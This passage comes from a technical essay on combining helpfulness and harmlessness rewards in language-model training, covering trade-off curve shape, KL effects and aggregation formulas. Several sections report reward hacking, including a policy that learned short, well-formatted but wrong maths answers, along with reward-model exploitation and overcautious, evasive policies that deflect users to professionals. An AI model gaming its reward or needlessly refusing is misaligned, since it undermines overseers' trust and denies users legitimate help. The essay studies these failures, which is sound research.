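**The network may not be able to represent a mixture.** Suppose a model writes two sentences and chooses the second without access to the first. Each sentence is helpful with probability p and cautious otherwise. Two helpful sentences score (1, 0), two cautious ones score (0, 1), and a contradictory pair scores (0, 0). The average scores are p² and (1 − p)², so at p = 0.5 the model scores (0.25, 0.25), well below the line joining (1, 0) and (0, 1). The front curves inward even though the model randomises, and a weighted sum would find only its two ends. An ordinary language model avoids this problem because each sentence can depend on the ones before it. Grand-Clément shows that a similar gap can appear when the objectives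 come from environments that respond differently to the same action. In that setting, the achievable set is still convex for policies that use their history, but may not be for policies that ignore it. Something like this could affect an assistant that talks to several kinds of user and doesn't retain earlier messages.

Merged models are the likeliest case in current practice. Merging two models half and half doesn't produce a model that behaves like each of them half the time, so nothing guarantees that the achievable set of merged models is convex. Kong and colleagues search over small networks that decide how to merge frozen models at each layer, and for that restricted family their worry about dents may be justified. (Their formula for the part of the front that a weighted sum can reach is the intersection of the front with its own convex hull. As printed, that is the whole front. They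 presumably mean the points on the hull's outer boundary.)

**Training may stop at a poor solution.** Even if the achievable set is convex, the optimiser may never get near its edge. The measured policies can then form any shape, including one with dents. Because these dents come from training, combining the rewards differently might not remove them.

**Decoding may be greedy.** If the developer always takes the most likely answer, a policy that favours the full answer by 52% to 48% gives it every time. This brings back the switch that the KL penalty had smoothed away and, on any single prompt, the dents. Choosing one answer from a list of candidates has the same effect. *DARC* (2026), which selects answers by trading their estimated value against risk, proves that a weighted sum can reproduce its choices only for points on the convex hull of the candidates. Over many prompts, the set of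 achievable averages is still close to convex, by the Shapley–Folkman argument.

The developer may care about something other than average scores. If the aim is for every answer to score at least 0.3 on both qualities, the partial answer always succeeds, but full answers and refusals never do, so randomising between them doesn't help. The set of achievable averages is still convex, but averages don't show whether every answer meets the minimum.

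### Choosing at random between two models

Even when a single network can't represent a mixture of two models, a developer can create one by serving both. For each conversation, the system picks the first model with probability α and the second otherwise. The mixture's average rewards then lie exactly on the line between the two models' average rewards, and the developer can move along that line by changing α, without further training. The system has to use the same model for the whole answer, because switching models between tokens would produce a different policy.

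In the first section's hypothetical example, an eager policy scored (9, 2), a cautious one scored (2, 9), and a weighted sum could never select the compromise at (4, 4). Choosing between the eager and cautious policies by coin flip gives an average score of (5.5, 5.5), which is higher than the compromise on both rewards. A developer who cares only about averages and can serve both models therefore has no reason to use the compromise.

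This also gives a simple check on claims about dents. If a trained policy scores below the line between two others at similar divergence, flipping a coin to choose between those two can already do better on average. This suggests that training fell short or that the network is restricted in some way. A new method for reaching dents should have to beat the coin flip as well as the weighted sum.

The construction requires hosting two models, and users may find the assistant inconsistent. It is also a weak safeguard. If half of all attempts go to a model that answers dangerous questions, a user who tries three times has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one answer. Permanently assigning each prompt to one model would stop users from getting an answer by repeating a prompt, but not by rewording it. Sending risky prompts to the cautious model and the rest to the eager one can do better than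 any point on the line, because each model then handles the prompts that suit it.

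## What shape do measured trade-off curves have?

If language models had non-convex fronts, weighted-sum sweeps of real models should show gaps between policies. Suppose a developer uses no KL penalty, trains every policy in a sweep to its optimum, and scores the policies with the training rewards. Each policy then has the highest achievable total for its own weights. By those weights, it scores at least as high as either neighbour, and so at least as high as any point on the line between them. The measured points therefore can't form a dent. If the achievable set has a non-convex region, the policies fall on either side of it and leave a gap.

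Jiang and colleagues tested weighted sums on two artificial fronts designed to be non-convex. Sixteen evenly spaced weights found only the two ends of each front, while Chebyshev scalarization found 16 distinct points. A dent in a weighted-sum sweep therefore means that the KL penalty, the training or the scoring has affected the curve. A gap in the sweep is also weak evidence of a non-convex front, since a small β can produce one on a convex front.

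### What published sweeps report

Rame and colleagues (2023) and Zhong and colleagues (2024) provided the early evidence. More recent sweeps include those by Jiang and colleagues, by Gu, Wang and colleagues (*ParetoHqD*, 2025), and by Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (*Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, 2026).

| Study | Model and task | Weighted-sum policies | Reported result |
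|---|---|---|---|
| Rame and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, summarising news and Reddit posts | Separate runs at several weights | Similar in shape to the curve of merged models, which bulges outward |
| Zhong and colleagues | Llama-1 and Llama-2 7B, helpfulness and harmlessness | One adjustable model at 11 weights | Smooth, bulging outward |
| Gu and colleagues | Llama-2 7B, assistant and summarisation tasks | Separate runs at 5 weights | Covers little of the front |
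| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B, summarising Reddit posts | One run at each of 6 weights | Unevenly spaced |
| Takakura and colleagues | Alpaca 7B, helpfulness and harmlessness | Runs at several weights, all with the same KL target | Ahead of a rival method in ordinary use, behind it when the best of four answers is chosen |

Rame and colleagues tested whether a merged model scores at least as well on every reward as the average of the two specialists' scores, weighted the same way as the merge. Choosing randomly between the specialists with those weights would achieve the same score on average. The merged models' curve lay above the straight line between the specialists. A difference in divergence probably doesn't explain this, because averaging parameters can't take a model farther from the starting point than the specialists are on average.

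However, a curve can bulge overall and still have a dent. Suppose a curve runs from (10, 0) to (0, 10) through policies at (8, 4), (5.5, 5.5) and (4, 8). All three policies lie beyond the line between the ends, but the middle one is below the line joining its neighbours, which passes through (6, 6). Detecting a dent therefore requires comparing policies with their neighbours as well as with the ends.

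Zhong and colleagues reported the clearest outward bulge. They kept β at 0.02 and scored Panacea with the training reward models. On Llama-2, three random seeds all gave smooth, convex fronts. The fronts are smooth partly because the weights are continuous inputs to a single network, so neighbouring points come from nearly the same parameters and share most of their training error. The front from 11 separately trained Llama-1 models was less smooth.

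They considered the convex shape a match with their theorem, but the match is loose because the theorem covers rewards with the KL penalty subtracted, while the plots show raw rewards. A raw curve at fixed β can take a different shape, as the calculation below shows.

Panacea also provides an indirect test. Zhong and colleagues trained it with DPO using a weighted sum and, separately, Chebyshev scalarization, which can reach non-convex regions. If the weighted sum had missed a large part of the front, Chebyshev should have had a larger hypervolume. The weighted sum's hypervolume was slightly larger on both models, at 0.322 against 0.317 on Llama-1 and 0.337 against 0.334 on Llama-2. These results show no sign of a region that only Chebyshev could reach, but they measure how accurately the trained models ranked pairs of answers, so they are weak evidence about average rewards.

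### A narrow sweep is weak evidence of a dent

Gu and colleagues come closest to reporting that the weighted sum fails. On the assistant task, the five RL policies they trained as a baseline had a hypervolume of 0.378, compared with 0.753 for their own method, which fine-tunes on small sets of high-scoring answers. They attribute the limited coverage of this baseline and others to linear scalarization, which they say fails on concave fronts.

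Their other measurements suggest a simpler cause. About 35.4% of the RL policies' answers had collapsed, meaning that they repeated a phrase more than three times or contained fewer than five words, so the sweep is a poor guide to what the model could achieve. RL began from a model fine-tuned on the training data, and fine-tuning on the full dataset without RL gave a nearly identical collapse rate of 35.7%, so the policies probably inherited the problem. When Gu and colleagues used a weighted sum to select just 100 good examples for fine-tuning, the rate was only 6.7%, so the weighted sum doesn't seem to cause collapse by itself.

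The paper shows a concave front, but the points on it are individual answers in a dataset. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores in the original Anthropic data formed a convex front, so Gu and colleagues constructed a subset with a concave one. Selecting training examples by weighted total then missed the concave region, as expected from the geometry of choosing among fixed points. A policy can avoid this limit on its average rewards by mixing answers. The plot also pools answers to different prompts, so its points are not all available as answers to any one prompt.

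The control experiment is more informative than the one with a concave front, because it shows that poor coverage can occur without a concave region. On the original data, whose front is convex, selection by weighted sum still produced less diverse policies than selection by direction in reward space.

### How a fixed β creates a dent

Most sweeps keep the KL coefficient β fixed, so the policy's KL divergence from the reference varies with the reward weights. When two rewards conflict, equal weights cancel much of the difference in reward between answers, and the policy stays close to the reference. It moves much farther at extreme weights, so policies in the middle of the curve have a lower KL divergence than those at the ends.

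The example with a full answer, a partial answer and a refusal shows how this affects the plot. The following calculation uses the exact optimum at helpfulness weights of 0.5, 0.65 and 1. In the first set of results, β is fixed at 0.2. In the second, β is adjusted so that every policy has the same divergence as the middle policy in the first set, 0.228.

| Helpfulness weight | Fixed β: KL | Fixed β: (helpful, harmless) | Matched KL: β | Matched KL: (helpful, harmless) |
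|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.024 | (0.477, 0.477) | 0.047 | (0.494, 0.494) |
| 0.65 | 0.228 | (0.738, 0.224) | 0.200 | (0.738, 0.224) |
| 1 | 0.870 | (0.965, 0.025) | 0.584 | (0.743, 0.210) |

At fixed β, the middle policy scores 0.738 on helpfulness and 0.224 on harmlessness. The straight line joining the first and last policies is at 0.235 harmlessness for the same helpfulness, so the policy lies 0.011 below the line and the curve bends inward there. At matched KL, the line is at 0.216 and the same policy lies 0.008 above it.

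The middle policy is unchanged. A random mixture of its two fixed-β neighbours can reach the point on the line at 0.235, but the mixture's divergence is 0.261, compared with 0.228 for the middle policy.

The KL penalty also limits how deep such a dent can be. The middle policy maximises its own penalised objective, so a mixture of its neighbours can't beat it there. Rearranging that statement gives

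$$w \cdot r_{\text{mix}} - w \cdot r_{\text{mid}} \;\le\; \beta\,\big(\mathrm{KL}_{\text{mix}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{mid}}\big)$$

where w holds the middle policy's weights and r the average rewards. In the example, the left side is 0.0040 and the right side is 0.0066. With β at 0.02, as in Panacea, a difference of 10 in divergence would permit a gap of only 0.2 points in the weighted total. A deeper dent must have another cause.

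A curve measured at fixed β can miss most of a front's bulge, even when the curve has no dent. If the scores of the reference policy's answers to each prompt follow a joint normal distribution, the optimal policy shifts the average rewards by the scores' covariance matrix times the weights, divided by β. Varying the weights at fixed β while keeping their sum at one then traces an exactly straight line, whatever the correlation between the rewards.

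For two uncorrelated, normally distributed rewards with standard deviations of 1 and β = 1, the gains over the reference are (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) at helpfulness weights of 1, 0.5 and 0. These points lie on a straight line. The two end policies have a divergence of 0.5 from the reference, and the middle one has 0.25. If the middle policy also had a divergence of 0.5, it would gain (0.71, 0.71), well outside the line. A fairly small departure from normally distributed scores can put a dent in the line.

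The easiest way to correct a finished sweep is to subtract β times the divergence from both rewards before plotting. The convexity theorems apply to these penalised scores. In the three-answer example, the middle policy moves to (0.693, 0.178), above the line between its neighbours, which is at 0.043 there. Jiang and colleagues calculated their language model results with and without the penalty, with β fixed at 0.05. Leaving out the penalty raised the even sweep's hypervolume from 3.76 to 4.00 and left the variation in spacing at 0.65, so the penalty seems to have been small compared with the rewards in their runs. However, hypervolume and spacing don't measure which way a curve bends.

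### Other causes of apparent dents

On a perfectly straight front, random error puts each interior point below the line joining its neighbours half the time. A sweep of 11 policies has nine interior points, so it will almost certainly show at least one apparent dent. Small evaluation sets increase the error. For Jiang and colleagues' method, the ratio of the longest gap to the shortest averaged 2.93 over ten batches of 64 prompts, with a standard deviation of 5.35.

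Testing too few weights can also make the curve misleading. The resulting policies may form two clusters with nothing between them, and a smooth curve drawn through them may bend inward where nobody has measured anything. With five policies, only three points lie between the endpoints, so one failed run can determine the apparent shape.

When Zhong and colleagues plotted Panacea's front at successive stages of training, the early fronts contained dominated policies. The model learned harmlessness quickly and helpfulness later, and the front became broad and convex only towards the end. If every run stops after the same number of steps, some policies may therefore not have learned the slower reward yet.

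Scoring policies with reward models that weren't used in training can also produce a dent. Suppose the training reward models score a partial answer (0.6, 0.6), a full answer (1, 0) and a refusal (0, 1). With equal weights and no KL penalty, the best policy always gives the partial answer. If a second pair of reward models scores the partial answer only (0.3, 0.3) and the other two the same as before, a plot of the second pair's scores has a deep dent. The policy is still optimal for its training rewards, but choosing between the full answer and the refusal with equal probability would average (0.5, 0.5) on the second pair.

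Win rates cause the same problem. A policy's win rate against a fixed opponent is an average over its answers, so a mixture of two policies still lies on the line between them. But the sweep optimised reward scores, so its policies may not be on the front for win rates. A dent in a win-rate plot shows that the judge and the reward models rank answers differently.

Over-optimising one reward model can inflate a policy's score enough to make the trade-off curve look dented inward. Policies that score (5, 5), (7, 4) and (9, 2) on two reward models form an outward bulge, because the straight line between the first and last is at 3.5 when the first reward is 7. If the last policy exploits the first reward model and scores 15 on it, the line rises to 4.4 at that point and the policy at (7, 4) falls below it. An independent judge might instead give the exploiting policy a low score on the first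 reward, which would make the curve bend back at the end.

Choosing the best of several answers can bend the curve the other way. Takakura and colleagues measured helpfulness after picking the most helpful of four answers, and harmlessness after picking the most harmless of four. A model that gives a full answer half the time and refuses otherwise would average (0.5, 0.5) ordinarily but score about (0.94, 0.94) on this measure, because four samples nearly always include one of each. The measured curve does bulge, but no single setting of the system achieves both scores at once.

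Takakura and colleagues also prove that the average reward under best-of-N selection is concave in the underlying policy. A random mixture of two underlying models therefore scores at least the average of the two on each reward, so the front never curves inward for this measure either. They say the proof doesn't apply to a softer version of the selection, which samples answers with probabilities that rise exponentially with their scores.

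### A test for a real dent

A developer who suspects a dent can test it by comparing the policy there with its neighbours on either side. The developer should choose the policy first and then collect new data for the comparison, because the deepest of nine apparent dents is likely to be partly due to chance.

1. **Match the divergence.** Retrain all three policies to the same KL divergence from the reference. Takakura and colleagues do this with a controller that raises β when divergence is above the target and lowers it when divergence is below, by at most 2% per step. Their target was 0.1. They also turned off GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would have distorted the objective.
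2. **Repeat the training.** Train each policy with several random seeds. Five or so would give a rough idea of how much the results vary between runs.
3. **Score the same prompts.** Have every policy answer the same held-out prompts, and score the answers with the reward models used in training. Scores from an independent judge are useful for detecting over-optimisation, but belong in a separate plot.
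4. **Estimate the distance to the line.** Calculate how far the middle policy lies below the line joining its neighbours, with a confidence interval that reflects variation between both prompts and seeds.
5. **Compare with a random mixture.** Choose one neighbour at random for each whole answer, with the probability that gives the mixture the middle policy's helpfulness.

The fourth step needs fewer answers than you would expect from separate error bars. In the fixed-β example, 1,000 sampled answers estimate the middle policy's harmlessness with a standard error of 0.011, which is as large as the dent. But most of that variation comes from how many of the sampled answers are refusals rather than full answers, and this moves the point along the line. With 1,000 answers from each of the three policies, the standard error of the distance to the line is only about 0.003. In real training, differences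 between seeds will probably cause more error than sampling.

The mixture needs no training, and its KL divergence from the reference model can't exceed the larger of its two neighbours' divergences. To estimate this divergence, the developer can sample answers from the mixture, calculate each answer's probability under both neighbours, and average the two probabilities in the mixing proportions. The developer then divides each answer's result by its probability under the reference model, takes the logarithm, and averages the logarithms over all the answers.

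If the middle policy is below the line according to the confidence interval, the shortfall is real, but the cause could be either the training or the network. To find out which, the developer can fine-tune a single network on answers sampled from the mixture. If it matches the mixture's rewards and divergence, the network could represent the better policy and RL failed to find it. If fine-tuning repeatedly fails to match the mixture, across seeds and with larger networks, that would be evidence that single networks of that kind have a non-convex front.

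None of the five studies ran this full test. Takakura and colleagues came closest. They held the KL target fixed and scored the results on 1,000 validation prompts with larger reward models than those used in training. But they were comparing two training methods, so they didn't test each policy against a mixture of its neighbours. Zhong and colleagues repeated Panacea's training with three seeds, but at fixed β. Rame and colleagues compared their results with the line, but only for the two ends.

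## When is adding rewards the wrong way to combine them?

The curves in the previous section plot average rewards, and an average can look balanced when no single answer is. In the running example, an even mix of full answers and refusals averages (0.5, 0.5) for helpfulness and harmlessness, which is higher than the partial answer's (0.4, 0.4). But each user of the mix gets either dangerous instructions or a refusal, and only the partial answer is passable on both qualities.

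With equal weights, a sum ranks both extremes above the partial answer, because a full point of helpfulness makes up for a complete lack of harmlessness. Changing the weights changes how much helpfulness is needed to offset missing harmlessness, but doesn't rule out the offset.

### Average rewards or single answers

A developer can apply a formula f to the average rewards, giving f(𝔼[r₁], 𝔼[r₂]), or apply it to each answer's scores and then average the results, giving 𝔼[f(r₁, r₂)]. The order makes no difference for a weighted sum, but it can change which behavior scores best for a minimum. If a model gives the full answer half the time and refuses the other half, the minimum of its average rewards is 0.5, but the average of its minimums is 0 because each answer has a minimum of 0. The partial answer scores 0.4 under both methods, so it loses to this mixture under the first method and beats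 it under the second.

RL researchers distinguish the scalarised expected return, which combines the average rewards, from the expected scalarised return, which averages the combined reward from each run. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) recommends the first when the same user runs a policy many times and the rewards accumulate, and the second when each run serves a different user. In its example, one policy averages 50% more than another on both objectives, yet scores zero on every run when a non-linear formula combines them. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* illustrates the first with a commuter, who can accept a rare traffic jam for a faster journey on average, and the second with a patient, who cares about their own outcome rather than the average over all patients.

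Most assistant answers are closer to the patient's case, and so is molecule design. *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to design molecules, rejects the plain average because the front between properties such as potency and drug-likeness is expected to be concave. A simpler reason is that a chemist needs one good molecule, and can't get it by averaging a potent, toxic one with a safe, inactive one.

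*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) adds a third option, combining the rewards at every step instead of over a whole episode. In a long conversation, this would suit a harm reward better than a total over all the replies, since one dangerous reply does damage even if the later ones are careful.

Combining rewards answer by answer is also easier to implement. It produces a single reward, so PPO and GRPO need no changes and the formula for the optimal policy still holds. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.2, training on the equal-weight sum produces the partial answer 23% of the time, compared with 79% when training on the minimum of each answer's rewards.

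The drawback of using the minimum is a lower average on both rewards, 0.42 instead of 0.48. That is even below the reference policy's 0.47. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) proves that for any formula that combines rewards answer by answer, a small training step changes each average reward in proportion to its covariance with the combined score. In the example, both rewards have a slightly negative covariance with the minimum, so both averages fall. A developer who chose the minimum to avoid extreme answers should expect this drop and not treat it as a fault.

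### A family of formulas

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, describe a family of formulas that runs from the weighted sum to the minimum:

$$r(x,y) = \left(\sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y)^p\right)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1$$

The scores must be positive. With p = 1 this is the weighted sum. As p falls, low scores count for more, until at p = −∞ only the lowest score matters. With equal weights, the partial answer scores higher than both extremes once p drops below about 0.76, which is a modest change from the weighted sum.

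Xiong and Singh introduce the formula for single answers, but their algorithm applies it to average rewards. That version is easier to compute because it can be split into a series of weighted-sum problems that existing methods solve. But it allows the coin flip between the full answer and the refusal. A developer who wants every answer to be balanced needs the version for single answers.

The table shows how several formulas score the three answers, with r₁ for helpfulness and r₂ for harmlessness:

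| Rule | Formula | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0.5r₁ + 0.5r₂ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | min(r₁, r₂) | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Product | r₁ × r₂ | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Geometric mean, floor of 0.01 | √(r₁ × r₂) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Threshold switch | r₂ if r₂ < 0.15, otherwise r₁ | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

*OneTrans-GSR* ranks lists of recommendations by a weighted geometric mean, and replaces very low scores with a floor value so that a single zero doesn't erase all differences on the other objectives. The paper notes that this formula guarantees neither improvement on every objective nor Pareto optimality. It also uses min-max scaling to compute scores within each group, which is risky with a geometric mean. If all the answers in a group are nearly perfect on one quality, the worst still gets the floor score and is penalized as if it had failed, even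 if it is only slightly worse than the others.

### Adding log-sigmoid scores

In 2024 Wang and colleagues derived a formula from an explicit goal, which was that the model's answers should be good in every respect. They call an answer good on a quality if a judge would prefer it to a reference answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of that is σ(rₖ − rₖ^ref), where σ is the sigmoid function. If the judgements of different qualities are independent for a given answer, the probability that it is good on all of them is the product. The logarithm of that product is the reward:

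$$u(x,y) = \sum_k \log \sigma\big(r_k(x,y) - r_k^{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Training on u with a KL penalty multiplies each answer's reference probability by p^(1/β), where p is the probability that the answer is good on everything. The sum therefore acts as a soft logical AND.

An earlier section compared two responses on two qualities. One beats the reference with 90% probability on both, and the other with probabilities of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores add up to the same total, but the products of their probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45. The transformed reward therefore favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8 when β is 1, and about 20 when β is 0.2.

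The slope of the log-sigmoid curve equals the probability that the judge would prefer the reference. It is 0.99 for an answer that almost always loses to the reference and 0.01 for one that almost always wins, so each reward's weight shrinks as the answer improves on that quality.

Unlike a plain sum, this formula can rank answers differently when every score and reference is multiplied by the same positive number. If the running example's scores were Bradley–Terry points and both references were 0.5, the curve would be almost straight over such a short range, and the full answer would still score higher than the partial one (−1.45 against −1.49). If every score and reference were ten times larger, the partial answer would score higher (−2.63 against −5.01).

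The independence assumption can also fail. Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being judged helpful and an 80% chance of being judged complete, and the two judgements always agree. Its chance of being judged both helpful and complete is 80%, but the formula multiplies the two chances and gives 64%. The overlapping quality therefore counts twice, as it does in an ordinary sum.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with PPO on a small PaLM 2 model, using reward models of 220 million parameters trained on the Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness data. For the baseline, they tried weights on helpfulness from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the best, which was 0.6. They also tested best-of-k selection, which picks the highest-scoring of up to 191 sampled answers. The best baseline weight in that test was 0.5. An answer counted as a win only if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's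 median on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

The transformed sum won more often than the tuned weighted sum at every level of KL divergence compared. At the same divergence, its answers also had more even scores on the two qualities. This is a fairly strong test, because the weighted sum had its best weight. But success was measured as a logical AND, which favors a method designed for that goal, and the judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models.

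The transformed version has no weights, so the reference scores set the balance between rewards. Lowering a reward's reference score makes that reward level off sooner, so training focuses more on the others. For PPO, the team set the helpfulness reference at the 75th percentile of the starting model's scores, rather than the median, to match the baseline's higher helpfulness weight.

### A curve borrowed from economics

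Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, start from the Inada conditions. These describe a consumer for whom the first units of a good matter enormously and later ones hardly at all. The transformed reward is

$$\tilde r = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(r-\tau+1)^{1-\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma} & \text{if } r > \tau \\[2ex] b\,(r-\tau) & \text{if } r \le \tau \end{cases}$$

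Here τ is a satisfactory score, γ controls how quickly further gains lose value, and b is the steepness of the penalty below τ (b is β in the paper). When γ is 1, the top line becomes ln(r − τ + 1).

After a grid search, the team chose τ = 0, γ = 1 and b = 2, and transformed only the harmlessness reward. A harmlessness score of 3 then counts as 1.39, and a score of −3 counts as −6. An answer scoring 3 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness totals −3, instead of 0 with a plain sum.

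They trained Gemma 2B with and without the transformation, and had the larger Gemma 2 27B compare the results. On harmlessness, 55% of comparisons were ties, and the judge preferred the model trained with the transformation in 75% of the rest. On helpfulness, it preferred that model 52% of the time.

The plain sum used equal weights throughout, which makes this a weaker test than the one by Wang and colleagues. Below τ, setting b to 2 is the same as doubling the weight on harmlessness, and a plain sum with that weight might have achieved some of the gain. Two further runs show which part of the curve matters:

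| Setting | Harmlessness wins (excluding ties) | Helpfulness wins (excluding ties) |
|---|---|---|
| Full transformation (γ = 1, b = 2) | 75% | 52% |
| No diminishing returns (γ = 0, b = 2) | 65% | 60% |
| No extra penalty (γ = 1, b = 1) | 88% | 7% |

Removing the diminishing returns moved the balance towards helpfulness and barely changed the average of the two win rates. Without the extra penalty, the model became evasive. This is strange, because flattening high harmlessness scores should give helpfulness more influence. Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to its settings.

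The two papers also disagree about the reference point. Wang and colleagues found that, for helpfulness alone, log-sigmoid training with a constant reference of zero did worse than training with raw rewards, because the zero point of Bradley–Terry scores can differ between prompts. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use a constant threshold of zero and consider a fixed threshold more scalable. That threshold worked with their reward models, but a developer would have to choose it again after retraining them.

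### Minimums and thresholds

If rewards are combined by taking their minimum, raising a high score can't make up for a low one. But the scores must share a scale and a zero point. If harmlessness scores are about five points higher than helpfulness scores, the minimum is nearly always the helpfulness score, so harmlessness has almost no effect on training. A constant offset like this doesn't matter in a plain sum, because it adds the same amount to every response's total.

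The minimum also gives no credit for improving anything except the weakest quality, so some developers use a softer version. Williams tried an average of the scores in which lower ones get more weight:

$$\sum_k \frac{e^{-r_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_k$$

An average that weights each reward in proportion to e^(−rₖ/T) can fall when one of the rewards rises. With T = 1 and a harmlessness score of 0, raising helpfulness from 1 to 3 lowers the combined reward from 0.27 to 0.14, because the weight on helpfulness shrinks faster than its score grows. This violates Williams's condition that a combination should be monotonic in every reward. The smooth minimum in *C-MORAL*, −T log Σ e^(−rₖ/T), always rises when any score does.

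Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) was an early example of using a threshold to switch between reward models instead of adding their scores. It trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. An answer received its safety score if that score was below 0.15 or if the team had tagged the prompt as likely to elicit unsafe answers. Otherwise it received its helpfulness score. The team then applied the inverse sigmoid to the chosen score and standardised the result to balance it against the KL penalty.

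On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but these unsafe answers were only 55% of all the unsafe answers. On an untagged prompt, the other 45% would have earned rewards for helpfulness alone. On tagged prompts, helpfulness didn't count, so the refusal in the running example would win with a score of 1. The switch also makes the reward jump at the threshold, so a small error by the safety model can change the reward drastically. An answer with a safety score of 0.14 earns 0.14, while one with a safety score of 0.16 and high helpfulness might earn 0.9.

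The medical system of Xu and colleagues adds up points for the facts an answer covers, but caps the total for important and insightful extras at twice the total for essential facts. An answer that leaves out every essential fact therefore gets nothing for the extras. Essential facts and penalties for errors have twice the weight of other items. Raising those two weights improved the ratio of correctly to incorrectly ranked pairs of answers from about 2:1 to 3:1.

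### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI used a product in training GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give the reward for an answer to a safety-related prompt as

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation has s = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. An extra 0.1 of helpfulness is worth 0.1 when s is 1 and 0.05 when s is 0.5.

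With an ordinary helpfulness score, a refusal would get as low a reward as a dangerous answer. OpenAI avoided this by having the helpfulness model also reward indirect help, such as a clear explanation of the refusal and useful alternatives. Multiplying the scores still lets helpfulness make up for some lack of safety, because an answer with h = 1 and s = 0.5 ties with one that has h = 0.5 and s = 1. A borderline violation can therefore score higher than a safe reply that is of little use.

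In a controlled experiment, the researchers trained two models with a set-up like that of o4-mini, one on refusals and one on safe completions. Human reviewers then compared their answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

| Measure | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful (ties excluded from wins) | 30% | 53% |

The share of answers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third. In automated grading on about 9,000 prompts, safety improved on dual-use questions, whose answers have both legitimate and harmful uses, but declined slightly on openly malicious requests. The models' unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% for the older o3, although those two models differ in many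 other ways.

These results support safe-completion training as a whole, but they can't show that multiplying h and s works better than adding them. The new method also changed the fine-tuning examples and the definition of helpfulness, and Yuan Yuan and colleagues did not train a model on the sum of h and s.

### When one reward runs away

Letting a high score on one reward make up for a low score on another is most dangerous when scores have no upper limit. Suppose a policy raises an answer's helpfulness from 3 to 8 points above the reference while its harmlessness falls from 2 points above to 3 below. In a plain sum, the changes cancel. If a log-sigmoid is applied to each score before summing, the helpfulness gain adds only 0.05 to the total, while the harmlessness loss subtracts 2.9.

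Very high scores are also the least trustworthy. Wang and colleagues point out that a reward model probably can't reliably distinguish an answer that beats the reference with 99% probability from one that does so with 99.9%. Yet at β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second answer relative to the first by about 10. Training on the transformed score multiplies them by 1.01.

In single-reward runs by Wang and colleagues, policies trained on raw helpfulness scores overused lists, and policies trained on raw harmlessness scores kept telling users to consult a professional. The transformation substantially reduced both problems. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues asked about hot dog toppings, the model trained on the plain sum replied with pleasantries, a smiley face and a disclaimer that it was not a doctor, while the model trained with the transformation suggested onions and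 garlic powder.

A transformation limits how much the policy gains by pushing the score further, but it can't correct a reward model that scores bad answers highly. Setting the reference too high weakens the limit because it makes the transformation nearly linear.

Limiting each score doesn't always prevent the problem either. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on mathematics with three rewards between 0 and 1, for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The policy had learned to write short, well-formatted, wrong answers, which earn 2 points out of 3, while a correct answer that fails the other two checks earns 1.

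After training with equally weighted rewards, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 55.9% to 37.5%. The weaker DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base improved from 8.5% to 15.9% with the same rewards, so the effect of equal weighting on accuracy depends on the model. Adjusting the weights during training raised Qwen's accuracy to 60.7%, but its format score was 70.2%, compared with 94.4% for fixed weights.

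Multiplying the three rewards would give short, wrong answers zero reward. The conditional length reward described earlier works on the same principle. But multiplying also makes the training signal sparser. If 10% of answers are correct, 30% have the right format and 90% are short enough, and these properties are independent, only 2.7% of answers earn any reward. About 80% of groups of eight would then contain no rewarded answer and would provide GRPO with no training signal. With a sum, the policy can learn the format first, which is useful as long as it goes on to learn to answer correctly.

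### The case for plain sums

A weighted sum has a constant exchange rate between rewards, so a developer can calculate from the weights how much extra harmlessness makes up for losing a point of helpfulness. With a product or a log-sigmoid, the rate depends on the answer being scored. Sums also work with methods that use less compute to try different weights. Xiong and Singh note that the formula for combining single-reward policies at decoding time fails when the exponent p in the combined reward isn't 1, because that reward is no longer a sum of the original ones.

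Many of the alternatives still add rewards after transforming them. The log-sigmoid and utility-inspired methods do this directly, and a geometric mean ranks answers in the same order as a weighted sum of the rewards' logarithms. The earlier results about scale, correlation and KL penalties therefore apply to the transformed rewards.

Williams found that models trained with different formulas for combining rewards differed by no more than noise, which is the best evidence that the formula may not matter much. But GPT-4-Turbo judged only which answer was better overall, which is a poor way to detect rare answers that fail badly on one quality. The study also used twelve overlapping rewards, and a low score on one of them may matter less than it would with two rewards that conflict.

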